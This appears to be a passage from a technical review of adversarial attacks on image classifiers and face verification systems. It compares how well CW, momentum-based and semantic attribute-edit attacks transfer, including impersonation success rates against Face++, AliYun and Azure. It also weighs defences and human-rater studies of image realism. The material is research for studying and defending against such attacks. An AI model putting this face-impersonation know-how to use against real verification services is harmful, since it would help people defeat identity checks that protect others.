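In the earlier linear example, another class led the target by 2 logits and each unit of distance cut that lead by 4, so CW stopped at a distance of 0.5. Suppose a second model has the same lead and an equally long gradient, but at 60 degrees to the first model's gradient. Because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, each unit of distance in CW's direction cuts the second model's lead by only 2, and at 0.5 the other class is still ahead by 1. The attack has to reach a distance of 1 to transfer, which it would do with κ = 2. A fixed-budget attack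 with ε = 1 would reach that distance without setting κ, because it uses its whole budget.

### Raising κ

Carlini and Wagner tested transfer on MNIST. They trained two networks, each on half of the training data, made adversarial examples for one and tried them on the other. The transfer rate rose steadily as the attack's confidence parameter κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. They advise anyone who proposes a defence to show that high-confidence examples from an undefended model do not transfer to it.

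*TREND* (2020) found that CW's L_2 attack transferred less well than PGD at κ = 0. Raising κ to 30 improved transfer but also increased the L_2 and L_infinity norms of the perturbation. A paper that tests transfer with CW at κ = 0 is using a setting that was not designed for transfer.

Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, SemanticAdv stops just past the decision boundary. In face verification, a stricter generation threshold pushes its adversarial examples further past that boundary, as a higher κ does in Carlini-Wagner.

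### Transfer between face verifiers

Qiu and colleagues made images against each of their four verifiers and tried them on the other three. The table gives the transfer rates, in per cent, for images made against the two softmax networks. All tests used a threshold with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. "Loose" images were generated using a threshold with the same rate, and "strict" images using one with a rate of one in 10,000.

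| Made for | Tested on | SemanticAdv, loose | CW, loose | SemanticAdv, strict | CW, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, softmax | 101 layers, softmax | 16.9 | 2.9 | 87.4 | 42.2 |
| 50 layers, softmax | 50 layers, cosine | 16.6 | 5.4 | 69.3 | 34.7 |
| 50 layers, softmax | 101 layers, cosine | 12.0 | 3.4 | 61.7 | 21.8 |
| 101 layers, softmax | 50 layers, softmax | 10.8 | 3.2 | 86.2 | 53.0 |
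| 101 layers, softmax | 50 layers, cosine | 20.2 | 7.9 | 83.7 | 57.9 |
| 101 layers, softmax | 101 layers, cosine | 23.6 | 8.0 | 88.8 | 61.7 |

At the same threshold, SemanticAdv transferred better than CW in all six rows. But the threshold mattered more than the choice of attack, since CW images at the strict threshold transferred better than SemanticAdv images at the loose one in every row. At the loose threshold, images made for the cosine networks transferred only 1.8% to 4.8% of the time for SemanticAdv and 0.5% to 2.0% for CW.

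The strict columns probably overstate SemanticAdv's advantage, because Qiu and colleagues tested only images that had already fooled the network they were made for. This excluded none of CW's images, but it excluded 16% of SemanticAdv's images for the 50-layer network and 23% of those for the 101-layer network. If the test drew on all 17 attributes, and every excluded image would also have failed against the other networks, including those images would lower SemanticAdv's strict rates to between 52% and 73%. It would still lead in every row, but its narrowest lead would shrink from 26 percentage points to 6.

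When generation and testing both used the strict threshold, transfer almost disappeared. The rate was 0.5% from the 101-layer softmax network to the 50-layer one, and zero for the other eleven pairs. Qiu and colleagues give no CW figures for this test.

Every image made for the 101-layer softmax network lay within a distance of 0.60 of its target on that network. The images matched their targets less closely on the 50-layer softmax network, where 86.2% were within 1.18 but only 0.5% were within 0.66. An operator can therefore stop nearly all of these transferred images with a strict threshold, but this lowers accuracy on ordinary pairs. An attacker can respond by generating images at an even smaller distance.

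### Two attacks built to transfer

MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They argue that an ordinary iterative attack overfits, because it follows every local bend in one model's loss and ends at an image that works only there. Their attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and moves in the direction of the total:

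g ← μ · g + gradient / ‖gradient‖_1

x ← x + α · sign(g).

The decay factor μ sets how much earlier gradients count, and the step size α is the limit ε divided by the number of steps. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 3, then −1, then 2 over three steps. Without momentum, the pixel value moves up, down and up. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2 and 4, so the pixel value moves up each time. The same paper also attacks several models at once by averaging their logits, since an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another.

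M-DI²-FGSM, as described in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), has a 50% chance at each step of randomly transforming the image before it computes the gradient. The transformation enlarges the 299 by 299 image to a random size below 330, then pads it with zeros, at random positions, to 330 by 330. A perturbation that works at many sizes and positions cannot depend on how the pixels line up with one network's filters.

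Xie and colleagues tested both on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that every network in the study classified correctly, with an L_infinity limit of 15 levels. The table gives success rates in per cent for images made to attack Inception v3. The last column gives the rates against a network whose training included adversarial examples from other models.

| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 152-layer ResNet | Hardened Inception-ResNet |
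|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 64.6 | 23.5 | 21.7 | 3.6 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 99.9 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Iterative with random resizing | 99.9 | 35.5 | 21.4 | 2.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 36.6 | 27.5 | 4.7 |
| M-DI²-FGSM | 99.9 | 63.9 | 47.9 | 7.0 |

All four iterative attacks tie on Inception v3, but their transfer rates to Inception v4 range from 15% to 64%. A tie on the attacked model is therefore a poor guide to transfer, even between pixel attacks.

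### Commercial face services

Qiu and colleagues then submitted images to three commercial services: Face++ from Megvii, AliYun from Alibaba, and Microsoft Azure. They made the images without querying the services. For CW and SemanticAdv, they attacked their own 101-layer softmax network at the strictest generation threshold, a distance of 0.30. For MI-FGSM, they used the version that attacks several models at once. They limited both MI-FGSM and M-DI²-FGSM to an L_infinity distance of 8 levels.

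The SemanticAdv paper also includes a control that first edits the face with StarGAN and then runs CW on the edited picture. The resulting images contain both a visible attribute change and pixel noise. If the edit itself were the reason for SemanticAdv's success, this control should do about as well.

The table gives success rates in per cent. Azure publishes no thresholds for particular false-positive rates, so an image counted as a success on Azure if it returned a match likelihood above 0.5.

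| Service and false-positive rate | Original face | Edited face, no attack | CW | Edit, then CW | MI-FGSM | M-DI²-FGSM | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++, 1 in 1,000 | 2.04 | 4.21 | 37.24 | 47.45 | 53.89 | 56.12 | 67.69 |
| Face++, 1 in 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 20.41 | 26.02 | 30.57 | 33.67 | 48.21 |
| AliYun, 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18.00 | 20.00 | 29.50 | 30.00 | 36.50 |
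| AliYun, 1 in 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.50 | 8.50 | 17.50 | 18.00 | 19.50 |
| Azure | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.09 | 5.56 | 10.82 | 12.04 | 15.63 |

In the first row, SemanticAdv leads plain CW by 30 points. Editing the face before running CW closes 10 points of that gap, so the edit accounts for about a third of it on Face++. The edit accounts for much less of the gap on AliYun. M-DI²-FGSM, which uses no edit, reduces the 30-point lead to 12.

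Qiu and colleagues do not state how many faces they submitted, but the percentages fit about 195 for Face++ and 200 for AliYun. SemanticAdv's lead over M-DI²-FGSM in the first row would then be 132 faces to 110, and a difference this large would arise by chance in about one test in 50. At AliYun's stricter threshold, the lead is 39 faces to 36, which is no evidence of a difference. They also do not state whether they tried one attribute per face or all 17. If they tried all 17 and counted a single success as enough, SemanticAdv had many more attempts than the other attacks.

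Lowering the generation threshold again greatly raised both attacks' success rates. On Face++ at one in 1,000, lowering it from 1.24 to 0.60 to 0.30 raised CW's rate from 9% to 29% to 37% and SemanticAdv's from 20% to 58% to 68%.

### Defences that filter the image

Three of the defences Qiu and colleagues tested alter the image before the verifier sees it:

- JPEG compression, at a setting of 0.75, discards fine detail.
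- Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours, using a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter.
- Bit-depth reduction, one of the methods in *Feature Squeezing*, rounds each value from 256 levels to 16.

At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, both attacks still succeeded often against all three. At one in 10,000, SemanticAdv did only marginally better than CW, according to the paper.

Larger changes probably survive because they span several rounding steps. With 16 levels, neighbouring values are 17 of the original levels apart. A change of 2 levels usually disappears in rounding, but about one time in eight it becomes a jump of 17, so a carefully shaped pattern turns into scattered specks. A change of 77 levels, such as the recoloured hair in the earlier example, remains as a shift of four or five steps. Any change that large would survive, whether or not it had a meaning.

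### Detecting attacks through attributes

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) describes AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability), a detector that finds the neurons in a face-recognition network that respond to features such as eyes, nose and mouth. It strengthens those neurons, weakens the rest, and flags the image as adversarial if the network's answer changes. The idea is that a correct answer should depend on features people can see.

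When set to flag 10% of unaltered images by mistake, AmI caught 8% of SemanticAdv's images and 12% of CW's, though such a detector might seem well suited to catching attribute edits. Flagging 10% of images at random would have done about as well, so the four-point difference is almost no evidence about the attacks.

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, had already reduced the detector's detection rate to 0% with untargeted pixel attacks that were not designed to evade it. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) replies that AmI is very sensitive to its settings, that other settings still work against Carlini's attack, and that Carlini counted only the detector's misses. Even if this reply is right, one result at one setting is weak evidence that attribute-based detection fails against semantic attacks in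 particular.

### Adversarial training

For the last defence, Qiu and colleagues trained two versions of a 50-layer ResNet to tell apart ten people from CelebA, one normally and the other on PGD images with an L_infinity limit of 8 levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | not given | 0 |
| Adversarial | 86.7 | 46.7 | 10.0 |

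The percentages fit a test set of about 30 images, which would mean 14 correct answers against 3. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the test is too small to measure it precisely. Guessing among the ten people would also give 10% accuracy.

This result is expected, because the network was trained on PGD images within 8 levels and tested on PGD images with the same limit, while SemanticAdv's images had no pixel limit. A PGD attack with a limit of 32 levels would also have done better than one with a limit of 8, and that would not be evidence of a new kind of weakness.

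### Whether the defences and attacks adapted

A fair test of a defence lets the attacker adapt to it. Either attack could include JPEG compression, blurring or bit-depth reduction in its search. Blurring has an exact gradient, and for JPEG and bit-depth reduction the attacker can use the kind of smooth approximation that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used against other defences. Qiu and colleagues describe no such step for either attack, so their results show which images survive a filter the attack didn't account for, but not which attack would do better if both adapted to the filter.

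The defences were not adapted to semantic changes either, and all but AmI target pixel noise. Laidlaw and colleagues' network resisted recolouring better after training on LPIPS attacks, but training on pixel noise hardly helped against Shapira and colleagues' face edits. A defender who expects attribute edits probably has to train on them.

### Size or meaning

SemanticAdv differs from M-DI²-FGSM in at least three ways. It has no pixel limit, it searches through an image generator's feature map, and it changes an attribute. The published tests vary all three at once, so they cannot show which one produces the lead.

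The attribute edit is the least likely explanation for SemanticAdv's higher transfer rates. The edit alone raised the match rate on Face++ only from 2% to 4%. In transfer between Qiu and colleagues' own verifiers, editing the image before running CW had mixed effects. For strict images made for the 101-layer softmax network, transfer rose from 53.0% to 61.5% on one verifier and from 61.7% to 69.5% on another, but fell from 57.9% to 57.0% on the third. SemanticAdv's transfer rates on the same three verifiers were 84% to 89%.

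That leaves size and the feature map. To match the L_2 norm of the recoloured hair in the earlier example, M-DI²-FGSM would need a limit of about 34 levels instead of 8. The feature map could also matter, because a decoder tends to produce broad, smooth changes, which may be more likely to affect other networks and less likely to be filtered out.

An experimenter could separate the effect of perturbation size from that of the semantic edit by running M-DI²-FGSM with perturbation limits of 8, 16 and 32 levels and plotting its transfer rate against L_2 and LPIPS distance alongside SemanticAdv's. If SemanticAdv still transferred better at equal distance, size would not fully explain its advantage. Blending towards a meaningless feature map of similar size, instead of an edited face, would then test whether the attribute contributes to transfer.

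### Transfer benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

M-DI²-FGSM was a strong baseline in 2019 but is no longer one. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. They generally limited pixel changes to 16 levels and made the adversarial images for a 50-layer ResNet. The table gives average untargeted success rates, in per cent, over seven other ordinary networks and over five defences: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and three methods that clean the image first.

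| Attack | Other ordinary networks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient sign | 19.6 | 24.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| M-DI²-FGSM | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | 43.6 |
| OPS | 96.5 | 82.0 |

The DiffAttack in the table attacks image classifiers by altering a diffusion model's latent code. It is unrelated to Ahmadieh and Karimian's face attack of the same name. It changes no labelled attribute, but it is the closest of the listed attacks to a semantic one. It transfers less well than M-DI²-FGSM to ordinary networks but better to defended ones, which fits the idea that changes made through a generator survive filtering. But the usual pixel limit may not have applied to DiffAttack, so larger changes to the image could again explain its better transfer to defended networks.

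OPS, a pixel attack that computes gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, beats both by a wide margin. A pixel attack can therefore transfer very well, and get past defences, without changing anything a person could name. OPS does require more computation, and Wang, Ge and colleagues urge researchers to report how much they use. They also recommend saving images as ordinary files before testing, which matters most for attacks like CW that make very small changes.

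The adversarially trained network misclassified about 40% of images even under the weakest attacks. It would probably have misclassified many of these without an attack, so the defence averages overstate how effective every attack is.

These figures may not carry over to face impersonation, which is a targeted attack. When OPS had to produce a chosen label, its average success rate over all 13 models fell from 91.2% to 37.7%, even with 300 steps instead of 10. L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine, had the highest average for targeted attacks at 56.6%, but it succeeded only 0.2% of the time against adversarial training.

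The choice of baseline also depends on the model used to make the adversarial images. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) finds that random resizing, which improves transfer from ordinary networks, can reduce it when the attacker's model is robust. An experimenter using a robust model should therefore run MI-FGSM with and without resizing.

Large benchmarks often exclude both CW and the semantic attacks compared with it. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) assembled 98 undefended and 92 defended models, but accepted only attacks with an L_infinity limit, which excludes CW's L_2 attack and any attack with no pixel limit. Work on semantic attacks has begun to report transfer more carefully. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) gives the success rate on the most resistant target model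 as well as the average. Its method's average success rate was at least 1.19 times that of competing methods, but on the most resistant model the minimum ratio was only 1.08.

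## Testing realism with human raters

SemanticAdv's larger changes help an attacker only if people accept the resulting faces as ordinary photographs. Of the two main papers that compare attribute edits with CW, the one by Joshi and colleagues includes no evaluation of image quality, according to *SCOOTER*. In the other, Qiu and colleagues ran a user study and report that SemanticAdv's images look better than CW's. But their result covers one demanding setting, and a similar study of other semantic attacks found the opposite.

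### SemanticAdv against CW

Qiu and colleagues recruited 77 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In each trial, a participant saw an original photograph and an altered copy for two seconds, in random order, and then chose the one that looked more reasonable. Five people judged each altered image, nobody did more than 50 trials, and the study collected 2,620 answers. People who could not tell the two apart would choose the altered image half the time.

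| Attack | Match distance when generated | Altered image chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 0.30 | 39.14 |
| CW | 0.30 | 30.27 |
| SemanticAdv | 1.24 | 45.42 |
| CW | 1.24 | not rated |

The main paper calls 39.14% close to random guessing, which is generous. If people choose the original whenever they notice the alteration, and guess otherwise, they choose the altered image in (1 − d)/2 of trials, where d is the share of trials in which they notice it. Under this assumption, 39.14% means that they noticed the alteration in 22% of trials. The same calculation gives 39% for CW and 9% for SemanticAdv at the looser threshold.

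SemanticAdv's lead at the strict threshold is probably not due to chance. Five people saw each image, so if the 2,620 answers were split evenly between the two attacks, they covered 262 images per attack. Even if those five people always agreed, so that each attack had only 262 independent answers, the lead would be about two standard errors.

The published margin of error is less trustworthy. It is 1.96 percentage points for all three results and for the 47.01% in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), an earlier study with almost the same design and 2,740 answers. Margins normally vary with the percentage and the number of answers. The usual formula for a 95% margin uses 1.96 as a multiplier, so the number may have ended up in the results by mistake.

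The larger problem is that there is no CW result at the looser threshold. The main comparison used the images from the attack on commercial services, and Qiu and colleagues write in the sample caption that they chose this strict setting "so that perturbations are visible". CW needs more noise to reach a threshold of 0.30 than one of 1.24, and its fixed penalty weight may have added even more. Loosening the threshold raised SemanticAdv's score by six points. If it raised CW's by more than 15, CW would score higher than SemanticAdv at that threshold.

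### A study that ranked CW higher

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) used a similar design to test their colour attack, cAdv, and their texture attack, tAdv. Participants saw each pair for three seconds and had to pick the realistic image. The attacks targeted an undefended ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Attack | Altered image chosen (%) |
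|---|---|
| Iterative gradient sign | 50.6 |
| CW | 49.7 |
| Spatial warping | 47.0 |
| cAdv, four versions | 42.7 to 47.6 |
| tAdv, four versions | 40.6 to 43.3 |

At least ten people judged each of at least 200 pairs per attack, so the margin of error is about two percentage points. By the earlier formula, people noticed CW's changes in at most about 5% of trials. Both pixel attacks did better than every version of the semantic attacks.

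Making cAdv more realistic also made it less robust to JPEG compression. After compression, its least convincing version still fooled the classifier 52% of the time and its most convincing version 38%, compared with 11.5% for CW. Comparing attacks on appearance alone would miss these differences.

The two studies can both be right because they tested different semantic attacks on different subjects. Using CW to fool an undefended object classifier was also much easier than using it to bring a face well inside a verifier's threshold.

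### How SCOOTER collects ratings

*SCOOTER* presents a more careful procedure for rating semantic attacks and reports results from 346 participants across six studies, one for each attack. Participants rate one image at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and never see an original and its altered copy side by side.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a service for online studies, and paid them for about 18 minutes' work. Each person first had to:

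- read five colour-vision plates correctly, because most of the attacks change colours;
- find the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs.

Each person then rated 50 unaltered photographs, 50 altered ones and six attention checks. Three of the checks were badly corrupted images, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more. Of 599 people invited, 346 remained.

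The photographs came from a set of 2,966 ImageNet images, which the researchers had checked for watermarks, filters and other signs of editing. The six attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained to withstand L_infinity changes of up to 4/255. SemAdv (the hue-and-saturation shift, not SemanticAdv), cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF) change colours, while DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models.

### Why a non-significant difference does not prove sameness

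An ordinary significance test assumes that altered and unaltered images have the same average rating and checks whether the data contradict this. A study with few raters will rarely detect a difference, even when the altered images look less realistic. An attack could therefore pass because too few people rated its images.

An equivalence test reverses the assumption. It supposes that the average ratings differ by more than some tolerance, here 0.2 points, and the attack passes only if the data rule this out in both directions. At the usual 5% level, this means that the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely between −0.2 and +0.2. Two invented studies show how the tests can disagree:

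| Study | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Shown equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few raters | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.28 to 1.28 | −0.16 to 1.16 | No | No |
| Many raters | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.17 | Yes | Yes |

The ordinary test would favour the attack in the first row, although its images may be more than a full point worse than real ones. In the second row, people rate the altered images lower, but the difference is too small to matter.

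To set the tolerance, the researchers repeatedly drew random groups of 50 participants from the first three studies. A group's average rating of unaltered photographs differed from the overall average by at most 0.19. The tolerance therefore reflects ordinary variation between groups of raters, not how large a gap would make someone suspicious in practice.

### All the attacks failed

The table gives the success rate against the ResNet-50 and the average ratings. The last row comes from a seventh study, in which 50 more people rated GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that works by transfer from other models.

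| Attack | Success (%) | Altered images | Unaltered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6 | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

None passed the equivalence test. Even the smallest gap is five times the tolerance, so there is little doubt that people can see a difference. Failing the test would not prove this by itself, since a very small study would fail too.

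The unaltered photographs all came from the same set, but their average rating varied between studies, from 0.49 to 1.03, and was lowest in the studies with the most convincing attacks. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA studies also took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the other four of the original six studies, which suggests that subtle alterations made them doubt real photographs as well. Ratings from separate studies are therefore hard to compare directly, and the gap between the ratings of unaltered and altered images within a study is a better guide than the rating of the altered images alone.

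The paper concludes that an attack's success against the model does not correlate with how realistic its images look. Its figures suggest that the more successful attacks were mostly easier to spot, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between success rate and gap across the seven attacks. This may be partly because people rated only successful images. AdvPP's score therefore rests on 241 photographs where a subtle change was enough to fool the model, whereas NCF's covers almost every photograph in the set.

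The robust target also matters because it usually forces an attack to make larger changes. In the paired study by Bhattad and colleagues, people chose cAdv's image 47.3% of the time, with nearly the same settings that scored −1.67 here. Participants here had also just studied examples of unnatural colouring and knew to look for it. These results are strong evidence against claims that such images always pass as unmodified, but weaker evidence about attacks on undefended models.

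### GPT-4o and automatic metrics

A full study costs about £215 per attack, so the researchers tested cheaper substitutes. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, much the same instructions as the human raters and asked it to rate every image, which cost at most about $5 per attack. They also compared people's ratings of individual images with 15 metrics that measure an altered image against its original, including LPIPS and SSIM. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, agreed best with people's ratings overall. The last column gives its rank correlation with those ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

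| Attack | People's average | GPT-4o's average | Altered images GPT-4o caught (%) | TOPIQ's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89 | 0.46 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90 | −0.06 |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95 | 0.13 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89 | 0.27 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29 | 0.10 |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61 | 0.14 |

GPT-4o rated 96% of unaltered photographs as real and detected most of the obvious alterations. It missed most of the AdvPP images, which people on average judged to be modified. It is therefore a cheap way to screen out clumsy attacks, but a "real" rating from it is weak evidence that people will find an image realistic.

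No metric did well on every attack. Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human ratings, because each NCF image had fewer than two ratings on average. That noise cannot explain the disagreement on AdvPP, whose images had about ten ratings each.

Metrics that compare whole sets of images did even worse. Fréchet distance, the measure behind the FID scores quoted for diffusion attacks, ranked NCF best and AdvPP worst, the reverse of people's ranking. But Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small sets, and AdvPP's set had 241 images while NCF's had about 2,700. The ranking may therefore reflect how often each attack succeeded as much as how its images looked.

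### No pixel attack under the same conditions

*SCOOTER* did not collect ratings for CW, PGD or any other attack with an L_p limit. Its results show that images from the semantic attacks it tested do not pass as unmodified, but not whether semantic attacks look better or worse than pixel attacks.

CW might well fail too. The target resists most L_infinity changes of up to 4/255, so a pixel attack would usually have to exceed that. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether bird photographs had been altered. Participants were poor at spotting changes of 1/255 or 2/255, but spotted most changes of 4/255 and more than 80% of changes of 8/255. This test was easier because each person saw the same photograph unaltered and at all four strengths. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019)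 reports that pixel attacks leave visible artefacts when they have to fool robust networks reliably.

Other pixel attacks are much harder to see at the same limit. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, people identified only 27.4% of altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. The size of CW's changes is therefore not enough to infer its rating.

The closest to a direct comparison is *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), in which 130 people judged whether single images were natural and realistic. They accepted 77.3% of PGD's images and 80.7% of those from the paper's own attack, which disguises large changes as natural styles. The paper describes the two attacks as equally stealthy. But with roughly 650 judgements per attack, the true difference could be anywhere from about one percentage point in PGD's favour to eight in the other attack's favour,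 so the study doesn't show whether one is more realistic or they are equal.

### Three questions about realism

The rating studies ask three different questions.

In *SCOOTER*, raters judge directly whether an image looks unmodified. The "same or different" test by Laidlaw and colleagues is stricter, because participants also see the original. They called identical pairs different 4.1% of the time, which gives a baseline for their other answers. This test is unfair to attribute edits, which are meant to be visible.

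Raters can be asked whether an image looks natural, but a photograph of someone with dyed hair can look natural whether or not anyone edited it. Their answers should be compared with a baseline from unperturbed images of the same kind. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), the unperturbed images also came from an image generator, and people judged 74.7% of them to be real. They judged 74.3% of one attack's images and 70.8% of another's to be real.

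**Is the true label or identity kept?** An adversarial example must keep it by definition. In the same paper, the majority label from three people matched the true one for 99.2% of the altered images. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which introduced the JSMA pixel attack, found that people read about 95% of digits correctly with or without the attack's changes. But in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), which generates images from scratch, all five annotators agreed on a label for only around half of the images.

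The table gives the likely answers for four kinds of altered face.

| Altered face | Unmodified? | Natural? | Same person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW, just past the threshold | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| CW, far past the threshold | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Well-made change of hair colour | Yes, unless the original is beside it | Yes | Yes |
| Face reshaped towards another person | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |

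Qiu and colleagues mixed the first two questions by asking raters which face looked more reasonable while the original was on screen, and they did not ask the third. They chose attributes that should preserve identity, but the search then pulls the face's embedding towards another person's. BoundStyle's altered faces often stopped looking like the same person to human viewers, so raters should check SemanticAdv's faces for this too. *SCOOTER*'s definition of an adversarial example requires the label to be preserved, but its participants rated images only for signs of modification. This omission matters most for ACA, whose images only vaguely resemble their originals.

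### A protocol for rating both kinds of attack

1. **Use the same photographs and target for every attack.** Rate only photographs on which all the attacks succeed. For faces, use the same target person and match distance, and test both a loose and a strict distance.
2. **Add two controls.** Include the unaltered photographs, and the edited faces without any adversarial search. The second control separates the editor's blur from the effects of the attack.
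3. **Mix all the versions in one session.** Show images singly, and show each person only one version of any photograph.
4. **Ask each question of a different group.** People who have been hunting for edits will judge naturalness more harshly.
5. **Test identity with a second photograph.** Show the altered face beside another picture of the source person, then beside one of the target, and ask whether each pair shows the same person. Compare the answers with those for unaltered faces.
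6. **Screen participants.** Check colour vision and attention, and fix the rules for exclusion in advance.
7. **Recruit enough people.** Fifty participants who each rate 50 altered and 50 unaltered images are a reasonable start for one attack. Several attacks in one session need more.
8. **Set the tolerance before collecting ratings.** The 0.2 points came from ratings of ImageNet photographs, so faces need a pilot study. Use the equivalence test to compare each attack with the unaltered images, and give a confidence interval for the difference between the pixel attack and the semantic one. The analysis should allow for some raters being harsher, and some photographs odder, than others.
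9. **Report each attack's success rate beside its ratings,** including the photographs on which it failed.
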